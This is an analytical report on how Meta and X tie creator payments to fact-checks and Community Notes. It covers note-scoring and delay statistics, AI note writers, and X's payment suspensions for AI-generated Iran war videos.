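What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) suggests that repeated false ratings do not reliably stop Meta from paying a page. The organisation, which campaigns for changes in how social media pays its users, worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian member of Meta's fact-checking programme. They identified 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, and compared the dates of the false ratings with archived lists of the accounts Meta was paying. Meta had enrolled 51 of the pages, or 18%, in at least one payment programme. It also invited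 nine repeat offenders into Content Monetization, including the page that Raskrinkavanje had checked most often, 464 times. At least one page collected 30 false ratings before Meta paused its payments, and there was no consistent link between the number of ratings and the penalty.

Of the pages that lost their payments, 84% got them back. Meta lifted more than half of the restrictions within a month and some after two days, in several cases while the "false" ratings still stood. A page that loses one month's payments a year keeps eleven-twelfths of its income, which is a small penalty for posting whatever draws the most reactions.

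The study can't show how well Meta screens new applicants, because it doesn't report how many of the other 239 pages applied for payment. It also covers mostly Bosnian pages and the ratings of one fact-checking organisation, and enforcement may differ elsewhere. Meta did not answer What to Fix's questions. But the result matches what Docot found in the Philippines, where pages kept their monetization status despite repeated flags. In both countries, Meta did not consistently stop paying pages after fact-checkers rated their content false.

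In July 2025 Meta announced that it would take away payments and some reach from accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's text, photos or videos without meaningful changes. Particle.news' *Meta Demonetizes Repeat Content Reusers and Tests Attribution Links on Facebook* (2025) also reported that Meta had acted against about 500,000 spam accounts and removed some 10 million profiles impersonating large content producers in the first half of that year. These figures count enforcement actions, so they don't show whether fewer people saw hoaxes afterwards. The rule would have caught Boris, who copied nearly everything he published. It does much less against someone who generates a new AI picture for each post, because the picture isn't copied, even if the event it shows never happened.

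### Why Meta dropped its American fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users, as on X. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, wrote that experts, like everyone else, have biases that affect what they choose to check, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool of censorship. He estimated that one or two in every ten of Meta's content removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

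That estimate covered Meta's enforcement of its own rules, not errors in the fact-checkers' ratings. The fact-checkers also pointed out that they had never removed a post and that Meta alone had decided what happened after a rating. If an 80% cut in distribution was too harsh a response to a disputed judgement, Meta could have kept the label and dropped the cut. Meta's concern had some basis, though, because someone has to choose which of many doubtful claims to check, and readers who distrust whoever chooses may also distrust the corrections.

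Meta had a political reason too. Donald Trump, who had accused the company of censoring conservatives and threatened Zuckerberg, was about to return to the presidency. When a reporter asked him that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably." None of this shows that Meta wanted hoaxes to stay uncorrected for longer. Its managers may have accepted weaker corrections mainly to avoid a fight with the new government.

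Meta told the Oversight Board that notes cover more than fact-checks did. Fact-checkers could rate only statements of fact, and Meta exempted politicians' posts from their ratings. Volunteers can attach notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, so a note could in principle appear under an AI fake that a candidate posts. Notes don't apply to paid posts, which excludes most of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms.

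The main thing lost in the US switch from fact-checks to Community Notes is the penalty. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* says the company would stop counting strikes against US-based accounts for sharing fact-checked content but keep the penalties in other countries. A Community Note doesn't lead to a strike, reduced distribution or lost payments. eMarketer's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* concluded that the ban on paying for posts that fact-checkers had rated false became "moot" when the fact-checking programme ended. That is true of American ratings, but the ban still formally exists in Bosnia and the Philippines.

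### What is known about Meta's notes

Meta began testing its notes in March 2025. By September its users had written about 15,000 notes and Meta had published 900 of them, or 6%, according to figures from the company's chief information security officer that Full Fact cites. Meta said that more than 68 million pieces of content viewed in the European Union carried fact-check labels in the second half of 2023. The figures aren't directly comparable because Meta automatically copied fact-check labels onto matching posts and has not said how many posts carried the 900 notes, but each note would have had to appear on more than 75,000 posts to match the labels.

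Nobody outside Meta can measure how quickly the notes appear. X publishes its notes, ratings and algorithm, but de la Fuente and colleagues noted that Meta had published none of these by late 2025. Meta told the Oversight Board, in confidence, how long its notes take on average to reach agreement. The Board therefore relied mainly on studies of X and did not evaluate how well the American programme works.

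Slaughter and colleagues found that a note on X reduced a post's later views by 13.5%, whereas Facebook claimed that a false rating from its fact-checkers reduced them by 80%. As a rough comparison, if a post gets half its remaining views every six hours, a fact-check could arrive about 15 hours later than a note and still prevent as many views. But a note that came 15 hours after the post would prevent about 2.4% of its total views, and a fact-check after three days only about 0.02%. If Meta's notes are as fast as X's and its fact-checkers were still as slow as in 2017, replacing fact-checks with notes could have slightly reduced the views of new hoaxes. If the fact-checkers were by then rating posts within a day, or if Facebook usually recognised copies of old hoaxes at once, the change made things worse. Meta has the data to settle this but hasn't published it.

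This calculation leaves out the notifications Meta sends when it publishes a note. They go to people who had already reposted the post, commented on it, or rated or requested a note. This reaches some of the early audience that a late label misses, but not people who only saw the post.

In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on which countries to leave out if it introduced community notes abroad. In its opinion, published on 26 March 2026, the Board recommended against introducing them in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and advised Meta to leave out, at first, countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks. In a repressive country, a volunteer who corrects the government may be in danger, and organised supporters of the government could vote to get false notes published. The Board also had "serious doubts" that notes could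 do much about harmful misinformation, because they appear late and Meta publishes so few of them.

The Board did not say whether Meta should keep its foreign fact-checkers, because Meta had not asked. Many of the organisations it consulted wanted both fact-checkers and notes, and a European network of fact-checkers proposed speeding up notes by certified members, for instance by approving them automatically. That could shorten the delay, but it would also bring back the experts whose judgement Zuckerberg said Americans no longer trusted. Notes already depend on professional fact-checks. According to research that de la Fuente and colleagues cite, notes on X that link to a fact-checking organisation appear about 90 minutes sooner on average than others. Meta has renewed its foreign fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less money, so a cut meant to save on fact-checking could also slow notes.

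Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, that it would follow the Board's main recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the proposed criteria and report on its progress, but did not commit to leaving out any particular country.

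## Community Notes on X and the loss of payment for corrected posts

Since October 2023, a note under a false post on X has cost the person who posted it that post's earnings, while a note on Meta's American platforms carries no penalty. X publishes its notes and the votes on them, so outsiders have been able to measure how late notes arrive and how much they slow a post's spread. They have learned much less about the effect of taking away the earnings.

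### What X pays for and when it stops paying

X made its first revenue-sharing payments in July 2023. It gave subscribers with large audiences a share of the income from ads among the replies to their posts, but only for ads that other paying subscribers saw. A false post that started a long argument could therefore earn more than a true one that nobody disputed, and replies pointing out the falsehood made the argument longer. In late 2024 X stopped counting ads and began paying for engagement from paying subscribers. The programme that replaced this one in September 2026 pays for the number of times paying subscribers view a post.

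On 29 October 2023, three weeks into the war between Israel and Hamas, Elon Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer qualify for a share of revenue. False pictures and videos of the war had been spreading widely on X. He wrote that the aim was to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism". A corrected post stays online, and the account still earns from its other posts. In 2026, however, X also began suspending payments to accounts over AI-generated videos of the Iran war.

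A note's effect on readers depends on how early it arrives, but a post loses payment even if the note arrives late. But the rule applies only once X shows the note to the public, and X never shows most of the notes that volunteers write.

### How a note gets written, rated and shown

To join Community Notes, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. Once their ratings have proved useful, they can write their own.

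A contributor picks a post, marks it as misleading or not, ticks reasons such as a factual error or altered media, and adds a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and its status stays at "needs more ratings" until at least five have rated it. In practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it publicly.

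X does not simply count the votes, because the larger political camp would then win every time. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main calculation. It converts each rating to 1, 0.5 or 0 and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, the note's viewpoint is f_n, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the rest. X's software infers the viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and X never asks contributors about their politics.

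When a rater and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive, so the formula already predicts approval and an approving vote raises i_n only a little. Approval from a rater on the other side exceeds the prediction, so it mostly raises i_n. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some smaller tests.

The calculation also pulls every score towards zero, as if each note began life with about nine ratings of zero. Let r be the average of a note's ratings after the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint, and k the number of ratings. Then

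i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, one with an average of 0.5 needs 36, and one with 0.45 needs 72. This stops a few friends from getting a note shown by themselves, but it also delays good notes until enough other people have rated them.

X recalculates note scores about once an hour, then waits another 30 to 60 minutes before showing a successful note to the public. Later votes can still remove it until X permanently locks its status two weeks after the note was written.

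Many notes never get the extra ratings they need. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every main test except the score. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Of those that were at least 180 days old, 69% had received no further ratings from established contributors after the third day.

### How long notes take

Published figures for the delay in Community Notes range from about six hours to 14 days. Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers timed and whether they reported a median or a mean. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, splits the wait for health notes into the time before somebody wrote the note and the time raters then took to reach a verdict.

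| Study | Notes or posts from | What it timed | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | December 2022 to December 2023 | Post to shown note | 14.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | Post to shown note | – | 61.4 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | Post to shown note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
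| de la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024 to March 2025 | Post to shown note | 15.6 hours | – |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | Written note to shown note | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| Fu and colleagues | Health notes to October 2025 | Post to written note | 6.1 to 7.1 hours | – |
| Fu and colleagues | Health notes to October 2025 | Written note to verdict | 6.4 to 7.3 hours | – |

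The studies found similar median times between a post and the display of its note, at about 15 hours. The means differ because some notes appear days later. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* followed each post for only 36 hours, which probably explains why its mean is so close to its median.

Subtracting the mean times reported by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues gives an average of 44 hours before anybody wrote the note that X eventually showed. For the typical note, this wait was about nine of the 15 hours before it appeared. Even if someone wrote the note instantly, it would still spend about six hours collecting votes, and by then a post with a half-life of six hours would have had 51% of its views instead of 83%.

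Health notes seem quicker to write than others, at six or seven hours, but Fu and colleagues timed only the 13% of their 48,295 notes that reached a verdict. Notes written late are less likely to reach one, so the typical health note probably took longer.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported the longest delays. It found in 2025 that notes took an average of 14 days from submission to publication, down from more than 100 days in 2022. That is over 15 times the 21.7 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found for what sounds like the same interval. Since X fixes a note's status after two weeks, an average of 14 days would mean that nearly every note appeared just before that deadline. The institute may have timed when a note's status became final instead of when readers could first see it. In 2022 notes had no deadline, and for most of that year only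 a small group of Americans could vote on them, so the wait has become shorter since then, even if 14 days overstates it.

Notes take longest to appear when people need them most. In de la Fuente and colleagues' sample of false claims about the 2024 hurricanes, the few posts that received a note got it after a median of 46 hours. If a post's views have a half-life of six hours, 99.5% of them would have come by then.

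### How few corrections the public sees

Laprevotte counted 857,256 Community Notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X showed 91,670, or 10.7%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which uses data up to June 2026, found that the share of notes shown had been falling since May 2024.

For someone who posts hoaxes, the share of posts that get a displayed note matters more than the share of notes that are displayed. Slaughter and colleagues found that 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ended up displaying one. Research that Laprevotte cites puts the figure at about 9%. Nobody knows the rate for all misleading posts, because many never get a proposed note, but it must be lower than either number.

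Some good notes also go unpublished. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, and X had published two. One of the misleading posts left without a note repeated the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Members of both parties can agree that a celebrity is alive, so a poster who invents a celebrity's death runs more risk of losing money than one who specialises in claims that divide the country along party lines.

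Contributors also use the system to argue with one another. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that when a post had more than one note, the writers disagreed 69% of the time about whether the post was misleading.

X doesn't pay the people who write Community Notes, whereas Weibo, a Chinese platform, pays users who correct false posts. About 40,000 people write at least one note on X in a given month, and since 2024 the most active 1% of them have written 36% of the notes that X showed. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

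Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also tested whether having a note published encourages people to write more. They compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes fell just short, since luck decides most cases that close to the line. The results were too uncertain to confirm that publication encouraged them. X pays people whose posts draw large audiences, but the reward it gives those who correct them, seeing their note published, may not persuade them to write again.

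### What a note does once it appears

Three research groups have measured how much a displayed note slows the spread of a post, each using a different method to estimate what would have happened without the note. The second column of figures also includes reposts made before the note appeared.

| Study | Reposts after the note | Total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | −46% | −12% |
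| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | −49% | −16% to −21% |
| Chuai and colleagues | −62% | −15% |

*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* compares 575 posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the threshold for publication, with 711 whose notes scored just below it. It checks the result by pairing posts that had spread almost identically until the note appeared.

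The larger estimate from Chuai and colleagues seems to result more from the dates they studied than from their method. They estimated a reduction of 24.5% in the programme's first month, in late 2022, and 70.5% 21 months later. For March to June 2023, the period Slaughter and colleagues studied, the monthly estimates from Chuai and colleagues were between 46% and 55%, close to the 46% that Slaughter and colleagues found. Notes may have become more persuasive as readers got used to them.

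All three groups found that notes had a much smaller effect on total reposts, because most reposts happen before the note. Slaughter and colleagues found that the quarter of posts noted soonest, within 12 hours, lost 24.9% of their total reposts, while the quarter noted latest, after 47 hours or more, lost 0.1%. Posts in the latest quarter gained views and replies after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to posts people had stopped looking at. Chuai and colleagues calculated that total reposts would have fallen by 53% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

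Notes work better than average against the kind of hoax that AI makes easy to produce. Slaughter and colleagues found that a note cut later reposts by about 51% when the post contained a single picture and by 38% when it had only text. The effect was also especially large when the note's writer had reported altered media. These averages cover different kinds of posts, so something other than the picture may explain part of the gap.

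Chuai and colleagues found that a note cut reposts by 59% for posts from accounts with a verification mark, compared with 74% for other accounts. For most of the period studied, the mark mainly meant that the account holder paid for an X subscription, which revenue sharing also requires. The accounts that X can pay are therefore mostly those whose posts lose the smallest share of reposts after a note, so losing the payment could matter more for them than for others.

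X now pays posters for views. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts with notes averaged 2.73 million views, 5.5% fewer than the 2.89 million they would have had without them. If earnings follow views, the note alone costs the poster about 5.5% of the post's income, and the no-payment rule takes the rest.

Some posters delete the post, which is the most complete correction but leaves readers without an explanation. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, 15.8% of posts with notes just above the threshold had disappeared, compared with 8.6% of those just below it, an increase of about 80%. Chuai and colleagues found that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds of deletion.

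### Whether AI writers have made notes faster

In September 2025 X began letting computer programs propose notes. Anyone can connect one, but it must first write 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks on their links, their tone and whether they address the claim. After that, its daily limit depends on how raters have judged its earlier notes. If the share rated helpful exceeds the share rated unhelpful by 10 percentage points, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20 points the limit rises to 500. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear.

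*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, covers the first seven months, to March 2026. The institute identified 24 active AI writers, which had produced 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39% of their notes, about three times the human rate, which suggests they may be useful against AI-made pictures and videos.

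The verdicts came no faster, though. The median time from writing a note to its verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be chance. This is expected under the voting system, because a program can write a note in minutes, but the note still has to wait for votes from the same volunteers.

X's own team reports much larger gains. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a program the team built on versions of Grok, the AI model of X's parent company. It drafts several notes for a post, discards those it expects raters to reject, and withdraws published proposals that start to collect bad ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. The total number of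 human and AI notes shown per day rose 86% from September 2025 to September 2026.

The team is evaluating its own product, and the comparison over time can't separate the effect of the AI writers from that of other changes. Laprevotte notes that in late 2025 X also added a second scoring model, which lets through notes with fewer ratings. That would have raised the number of shown notes even without AI writers. The team releases the program's code, and X publishes the underlying notes, so outsiders can check much of the paper.

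Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer proposed the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and somebody else had proposed one. This doesn't conflict with the result from R Street Institute, which timed the wait after a note was written. Neither study timed the whole interval from the post to the displayed note, which is the one that matters to readers.

The programs don't start at once either, because X mainly offers them posts that users have already questioned, by requesting a note or asking Grok whether a claim is true. In June 2026 the typical post was about three hours old when it entered the largest list available to AI writers and about ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which holds the posts with the most requests. If an AI note went up three hours after the post and then waited six hours for votes, it would reach readers after nine hours.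 By then a post with a half-life of six hours has had 65% of its views, compared with the 83% that a typical human note misses. But in a study by Li and Bakker, which Miller and colleagues cite, the AI writer proposed its notes later than human writers did, although the notes did better than average.

The evidence for a gain in coverage seems stronger than the evidence for a gain in speed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI, so humans might have left many of those posts uncorrected. Another 30% had notes proposed only by humans.

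X's attempt to combine the two has gone less well so far. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted "collaborative notes", which it rewrites after volunteers rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the rewriting improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached the public, against 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Collaborative notes also took longer to reach a verdict. The typical one had five raters, compared with 23 for the typical human note, and most people who rated an early draft did not come back for the next one. About three-quarters of the posts involved had no other proposed note, so the few collaborative notes that succeed are mostly on posts that would otherwise have none.

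### Whether the lost payment changed anything

No published study separates the effect of losing the payment from the effect of the note itself. Slaughter and colleagues collected the posts they studied between March and June 2023, before X had paid anyone. The data in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* include only about a month under the rule. Chuai and colleagues used data from before and after October 2023, but they mainly measured reposts, and the readers who repost have no reason to care whether the poster gets paid. Chuai, Renault and colleagues later studied corrected users but did not consider which accounts X was paying, so that study can't separate the two effects either.

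In a rough comparison, the median delay was 14.3 hours in a sample almost entirely from before the rule and 15.6 hours in one entirely from after it. Corrections on X therefore did not speed up after posters began losing money over them. There is no obvious reason they would have, since the rule doesn't pay the people who write or rate notes, and it doesn't change the number of votes a note needs.

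Deletions are a better place to look for an effect of the rule. Before it, posters motivated by money had a reason to leave a corrected post online because it kept earning. Under the rule, a corrected post earns nothing, so deletions should become more common. The deletion rates in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* imply that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by about 99%. Chuai and colleagues, whose data include more than seven months under the rule, found that it raised the odds by 103%. The periods overlap and the samples differ, so the comparison could miss a modest effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

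Musk wanted the loss of payment to deter people from posting doubtful claims in the first place. To test for this effect, a researcher could compare accounts just above and just below the 5 million impressions that X used to require for payment, before and after 29 October 2023. Only X could do this properly, because it publishes its notes and votes but not which accounts it pays or how much. It has not published such a study.

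### The case for the rule and the campaigns against notes

X argues that the rule stops people from profiting from a falsehood without removing the post or requiring the company to decide what is true. Volunteers who usually disagree make the decision, so it should be hard for one party to strip its opponents of their income. Musk also argued that anyone who tried to use notes to cut other people's earnings would be easy to spot, because the code and data are public. The notes that do appear are often accurate. In one study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals found 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate.

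A note doesn't always mean the poster lied, since many notes add context to a claim that is literally true. R Street Institute found that human writers ticked "missing important context" on about 60% of the notes that called a post misleading, and AI writers did so on 80%. Yet a poster who has left something out loses the same payment as one who has faked a video. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that some of the notes X showed cited Russian state outlets such as *Sputnik* and *RT*, but they saw no strong evidence that foreign campaigns had manipulated the system.

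The rule also gives posters a financial reason to fight a note. When influencers such as Jackson Hinkle get their followers to vote down a note, they now protect the post's income as well as its reputation. Hinkle made his appeals after the rule took effect, and he ranked twelfth among the most-noted authors that de la Fuente and colleagues identified. Nobody has shown that money was his motive, and people resented being corrected long before X began paying them.

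Musk's argument about open data only partly applies to such appeals. Anyone can find a sudden wave of "unhelpful" votes in the data afterwards, but by then some readers have already missed the note. Research that Laprevotte cites found in simulations that an organised minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

Laprevotte has proposed a way to publish notes faster and make them harder to vote down. The system would publish a new note once its support was at least as strong as that for five notes X had already accepted, and its opposition was no stronger. The note would also have to survive one additional hostile vote. When applied to past ratings on top of X's current system, the rule added 35,945 notes to those X had shown. When both systems published the same note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier, and much earlier for the slowest notes.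 Raters X had picked at random found the added notes about as helpful as those only X's system published.

In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current system and 5.6% under the new rule. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed under the new rule, up from 4.0% under the current system. As long as a displayed note cancels a payment, the new rule would also make it easier for a small group to take away an opponent's income.

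## AI-generated videos of the Iran war and X's payment suspensions

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, X raised the penalty for posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the AI. An account that does so now loses all payments for 90 days, rather than only the earnings from that post. Fakes about the war kept spreading after that, and X appears never to have said how many accounts it suspended from payments.

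### Fake footage from the first days

People have passed off unrelated clips as war footage for years. 404 Media (2026) noted that the same three clips from Arma 3, a military video game, turned up at the start of every new conflict for a decade. During the Iran war, people also made new fakes with AI. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 different ones in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder. Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes on X that mentioned AI after the war began. In the two months before its analysis, such notes made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election. Some of these notes probably called genuine footage fake, though.

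BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. By 3 March Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist on the team, had pointed out its misshapen cars and the unnatural voice exclaiming over the explosions, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic*. Grok kept telling users that the video was real, and one person who had shared it cited Grok as proof. Three days later a screenshot of a similar video was circulating on Facebook. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) rated it false.

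Another fake showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, and BBC Verify put its views in the tens of millions. Iran was firing at Dubai, and genuine videos showed smoke near the tower. In the first week of the war, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that nothing had hit the building. It identified a video of a rocket strike there as AI-made by its cartoonish smoke and debris, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*.

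PolitiFact took about a day to debunk a compilation of supposed strikes on Iranian military bases, which an account had posted on X on 1 March. Somebody had already shared the video in December 2025 as footage of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Dale's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* reported that three of its clips appear to be AI-generated and one is real but from 2025. A day is quick for a professional fact-check, but a typical post gets most of its views sooner than that.

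### The rule of 3 March

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the rule in a post on X. X suspends payments to an account for 90 days after a first violation and permanently after another. It identifies a violation when the post gets a Community Note, or when it finds metadata (stored information about how a file was made) or other signals from an AI tool in the file. The video stays online either way, and Bier did not say that X would show it to fewer people.

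This was X's first requirement that users disclose AI, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It applies only to videos, so it doesn't cover the AI pictures of rescuers recovering the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. It also doesn't cover video game footage, such as a clip captioned as an Iranian plane attacking an American ship. That clip drew over seven million views, and the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, shared it before deleting his post. Dale adds that the overwhelming majority of X's users are outside the payment programme, so they have no payments to lose.

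A poster can also avoid the penalty by disclosing that the video was made with AI. Gizmodo pointed out that X had not said how large the disclosure must be, or whether a few words in the post would be enough. Even from a clear label, viewers learn only that AI was used, not that the attack in the video never happened.

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, looked at how often notes would have triggered the rule, using data up to the evening before Bier's announcement. They found 11 posts with a displayed note about unlabelled or misleading AI material on the war, which had over 36 million views. At least 38 other notes had too few votes for X to display them, and the posts they were attached to had 47 million views. All the accounts behind the 11 posts had the blue tick that X requires for payment. One belonged to the American businessman Grant Cardone, who had shared a video of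 the Burj Khalifa on fire. He ignored Bier's request to label it, and in mid-March the post was still online with more than two million views.

### Who was posting the videos

In replies quoted in NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos*, Bier called the people posting AI war videos "broke people" and said that 99% of cases were attempts to game X's payments. His main example was a man in Pakistan who ran 31 accounts that posted such videos. Tress reports in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* that all 31 were hacked accounts, renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began. X had also acted against "IDF Girl" accounts, which used the name of Israel's army and were likewise run from Pakistan.

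X has not published the data behind that figure. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran, attributes most of the videos to influence networks linked to the Iranian government. Both claims could be true, because Bier was describing who posts the videos and FDD was describing who produces them. For example, a man in Pakistan can repost a propaganda video made in Tehran to earn money.

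The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X and could not tell whether money or ideology motivated them. Its report, *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), covers 28 February to 27 March. The networks passed off many of their accounts as news outlets, and at least 80% of each network's reposts were of its own accounts. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from one network, but ISD found no other sign of state backing.

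The last row of the table illustrates what X could have paid them. It uses an estimate of $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users, which Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, gave BBC Verify. It assumes that every view came from a verified user and that every account was in the programme, so the real sums must have been much lower.

| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
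|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South and Southeast Asia |
| Paid X subscription | Nearly two-thirds bought one after the start of February | All |
| Views in the month | 772 million | 370 million |
| Most X could have paid | $6,200 to $9,300 | $3,000 to $4,400 |

Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer", but at his rate 41 accounts with more than a billion views would have earned less than $14,000 in total. The business makes sense only for someone who can produce fakes at almost no cost and run many accounts at once. Many of those views went to posts without AI. The BRICS4CLICKS network's most viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

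### What a suspension costs different posters

To deter a hoaxer who is after money, a penalty must exceed what the fake earns by enough to make up for the times X misses it. For example, if an AI war video earns $10 from a million impressions by verified users and X catches 22% of such videos, the penalty must exceed about $35, or 3.5 times the earnings. The 22% assumes that X catches videos at the rate it had displayed notes in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample, 11 of 49.

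A creator who makes $10 a day from honest posts would lose $900 in a 90-day suspension, so posting fakes would lose them money on average even if X caught only 2% of the fakes. But someone with 31 accounts can keep using the other 30 and replace the one X suspends. If a replacement costs $20, each fake still brings in about $3 on average. The permanent ban for a second violation is no added deterrent to a poster who abandons each account after the first.

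The 22% is a guess. It leaves out posts for which nobody had proposed a note, which makes it too high, and fakes that X could catch through metadata, which lowers it. If X caught only 5%, the necessary penalty would rise to $190. A creator with a steady income would still lose more than that from a suspension, but the man in Pakistan wouldn't. The suspension is therefore weakest against the people Bier blamed for nearly all of the videos.

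### Evidence from after the rule

In mid-March, Chopra, Dubey and Pestre of the news agency AFP reported in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* that the agency's fact-checkers were still finding AI fakes on X, many from accounts with blue ticks. The videos included scenes of a destroyed US fleet and of captured American soldiers kneeling beside Iranian flags. Joe Bodnar of ISD told them that his feeds were "still flooded" and that creators did not seem deterred. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel that had more views than Bier's announcement. X did not reply when AFP asked how many accounts it had cut off.

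ISD's study, published on 15 April, found that X enforced the rule inconsistently. A video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, which drew more than 11 million views, carried an AI label. Others from the same network, showing captured American soldiers and US jets being shot down, had no label and also drew millions of views. X had removed many of the two networks' accounts by the time ISD published, though ISD could not tell whether X knew they were connected. Removing an account also takes down its videos, so the removals did more to correct the record than suspending payments could.

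This evidence doesn't show how much the rule achieved. Neither AFP nor ISD compared the number of fakes before and after 3 March, and much of the criticism comes from ISD. The fighting also continued, which would have kept up demand for war videos whatever X did. X could compare AI war videos from accounts it was paying with those from accounts it was not, before and after the rule, but it has not published such a comparison.

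Fakes were still reaching large audiences three months later. On 10 June, during renewed fighting, accounts began sharing an AI video of Iranian soldiers firing a rocket at an American helicopter. The Express Tribune (2026) published a fact-check by iVerify the next day, when the post had 4.9 million views.

X has since changed its payments for other reasons. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported that in July X began using Grok to find accounts that beg for likes and replies and remove them from the programme. Software can recognise such begging much more easily than a fake missile strike. Pavithran, in *New rules revealed*, reported that X then closed the whole programme because its incentives had become "misaligned", according to X's head of creators, who complained of people reusing others' work.

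The new programme keeps the 90-day rule, but its entry conditions may have more effect. X now reviews each application and pays only residents of listed countries. Pakistan is not on the list, nor are Iraq, Lebanon, Syria or Yemen, which ISD gave as examples of where the BRICS4CLICKS accounts seemed to be. But Bangladesh, India and Indonesia are on it, and a poster can disguise an account's location.

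### Why the suspension doesn't speed up the correction

A note can trigger a suspension only after X displays it, typically about 15 hours after the post, and the rule doesn't shorten that wait. The rule also gives paid accounts even more reason to organise votes against a note, because a note can now cost them three months of income, not just the income from one post.

The rule could speed up corrections if posters who feared a suspension labelled or deleted their videos before a note appeared. Cardone did neither, even when X's head of product asked him to. Nobody appears to have measured how many other posters did either, or how long notes took to appear on the war videos.

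Metadata could work much faster, because X could check a file as the user uploads it and label the video before anybody sees it. But Bier mentioned metadata only as a reason to stop payments. Posters can also strip out the metadata, and an audit by Silverman and Mantzarlis's publication found that AI tools apply it unevenly and platforms detect it inconsistently.

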